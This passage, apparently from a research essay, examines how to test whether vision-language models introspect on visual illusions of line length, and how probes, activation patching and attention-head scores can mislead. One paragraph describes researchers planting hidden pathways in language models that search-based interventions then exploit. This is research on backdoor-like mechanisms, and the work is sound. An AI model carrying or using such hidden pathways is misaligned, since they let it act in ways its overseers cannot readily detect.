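| Frozen probe | No biased length needed | Biased length | Biased length that matches the reports |
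| Change the biased length and ask "looks" | No change | Same result as for "is" | Answer moves |
| Change the biased length and ask "is" | No change | Answer moves, unless the model trusts the stated lengths | No change |
| Second model predicts the "looks" answers after the change | As well as before | Worse, if the answers move | Worse |

Recall here includes general rules about what makes a line look longer. A model might apply such a rule to a new figure and show a consistent bias in the nulling test, but changing its estimate of the line's length shouldn't change its answer. Only comparing the "looks" and "is" answers distinguishes introspection from bias alone.

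The results might fit none of the columns. For example, if the "is" answer changed but the "looks" answer didn't, the model would seem to be measuring the lines for the physical question and using a rule for the appearance question.

If neither answer changed, the model might not use the biased length at all, or might use it without reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a case of unreported use. An injected pain state changed a model's behaviour and could still be read where the answer formed. The model could be trained to name the state perfectly, but without that training it hardly ever reported it more often than in matched controls. Researchers could check for unreported use of the biased length by asking the model to mark the midpoint of each line, which might reveal a bias that its one-word answers don't.

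If only the "looks" answer changed, and the model gave it without first reasoning in writing, the report would meet all of Lindsey's criteria except perhaps metacognitive representation. The model might use its visual estimate to answer questions containing "looks" and the prompt to answer questions containing "actually", without representing the estimate as an estimate.

### How the internal evidence could mislead

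A probe can find a value that has little influence on the answer. Zhou and colleagues, who studied pictures such as the three-legged ostrich, compared changes in their probe's reading with changes in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's output. A change of one standard deviation in the reading went with a change of only 0.12 in the output in layers 12 to 23, but 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. A probe could find the biased length in the earlier layers even if the model barely used it there.

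Showing that a change to the activations changes the answer isn't conclusive either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose part of a layer holds two numbers. The first is 2 for picture A and 0 for picture B, but later layers ignore it. The second can affect the answer, but it is 0 for both pictures, so that pathway is dormant.

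A researcher looking for a single direction might choose the diagonal between the two numbers, because the pictures differ along it and moving along it can change the answer. Copying A's value along the diagonal into B's run changes B from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it didn't have for either picture, and the answer changes. The researcher could easily conclude that the model stores the difference between A and B along the diagonal.

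Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a text model that had to choose between two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it, by 8%. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues argued that effects like this can still be meaningful.

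The danger is greatest when a search chooses a direction because it changes the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models, then ran such a search. The pathways had no effect on ordinary prompts, but in one group of tests, 81–100% of the search's successes worked mainly through them.

Researchers studying an illusion should therefore take the direction from plain lines instead of searching for whatever changes the "looks" answer. They should also replace all the activations at the same image tokens with those from the control image. If replacing them all has almost no effect but changing the single direction has a large one, they may have activated a dormant pathway. Keeping the change small is sensible but not enough, because *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even a change of normal size can activate such a pathway.

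Strong attention to the pattern around the left line may also be poor evidence that a head causes the illusion. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by their attention to relevant parts of pictures, in 12 different ways, and took the top 100 from each ranking. They then forced those heads to attend to a chosen part of the picture. None of the 12 sets steered the model's answers better than random heads from the same layers.

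The random sets' scores also ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so the result of a comparison with just one of them could have depended heavily on which one was chosen. Blocking the heads' attention to the image worked better as a test. Two of the 12 sets then had a far larger effect than any of 250 random sets.

However, switching off heads one at a time may miss the ones that matter. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found that in 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the effect. They also found that how much a head attended to the image was a poor guide to its contribution.

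### What current tools can do

Two methods from 2026 could help find where a bias enters an open-weight model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, February 2026) adapts circuit tracing to Gemma-3-4B. Circuit tracing maps how features inside a model, such as visual concepts, contribute to later features and finally to the answer. For part of each language-model layer, the researchers trained a substitute that does approximately the same calculation with only 48 features active at a time. They then graphed how the features influence each other, and human experts grouped the features into a circuit.

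For an illusion, such a graph could show whether features for the surrounding pattern feed into features for length. But the graph describes the substitute model, which only approximates the original, and the researchers also ran their interventions on the substitute. The method doesn't break down the vision encoder into features, so it would miss the origin of a bias that arises there. It also holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why the model attends to the surrounding pattern.

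In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), Liu, Zhong and colleagues applied activation patching to five models that reported objects not in the image. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one component at a time to see how much of the correct answer returned. Scaling down the components associated with errors reduced false reports by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points.

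Adding noise to all the image tokens removes the lines along with the illusion. A better way to find the source of a length bias would be to start from the control image, copy in activations from the illusion image, and see which components bring the bias back. The components found by Liu, Zhong and colleagues may not be the right ones, since suppressing them helped with errors about relations between objects but not with errors about attributes, and length is an attribute.

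Outside researchers can't use either tool on a closed model, because they can't read or change its activations. They can still choose a figure, measure the bias by nulling and test a second model's predictions. Watanabe and colleagues could only infer from similar answers that commercial models might share the mechanism they proposed for Qwen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave some of the clearest separate answers to "looks" and "is" questions, but only Anthropic or someone it gave access could train the probes and change the biased length.
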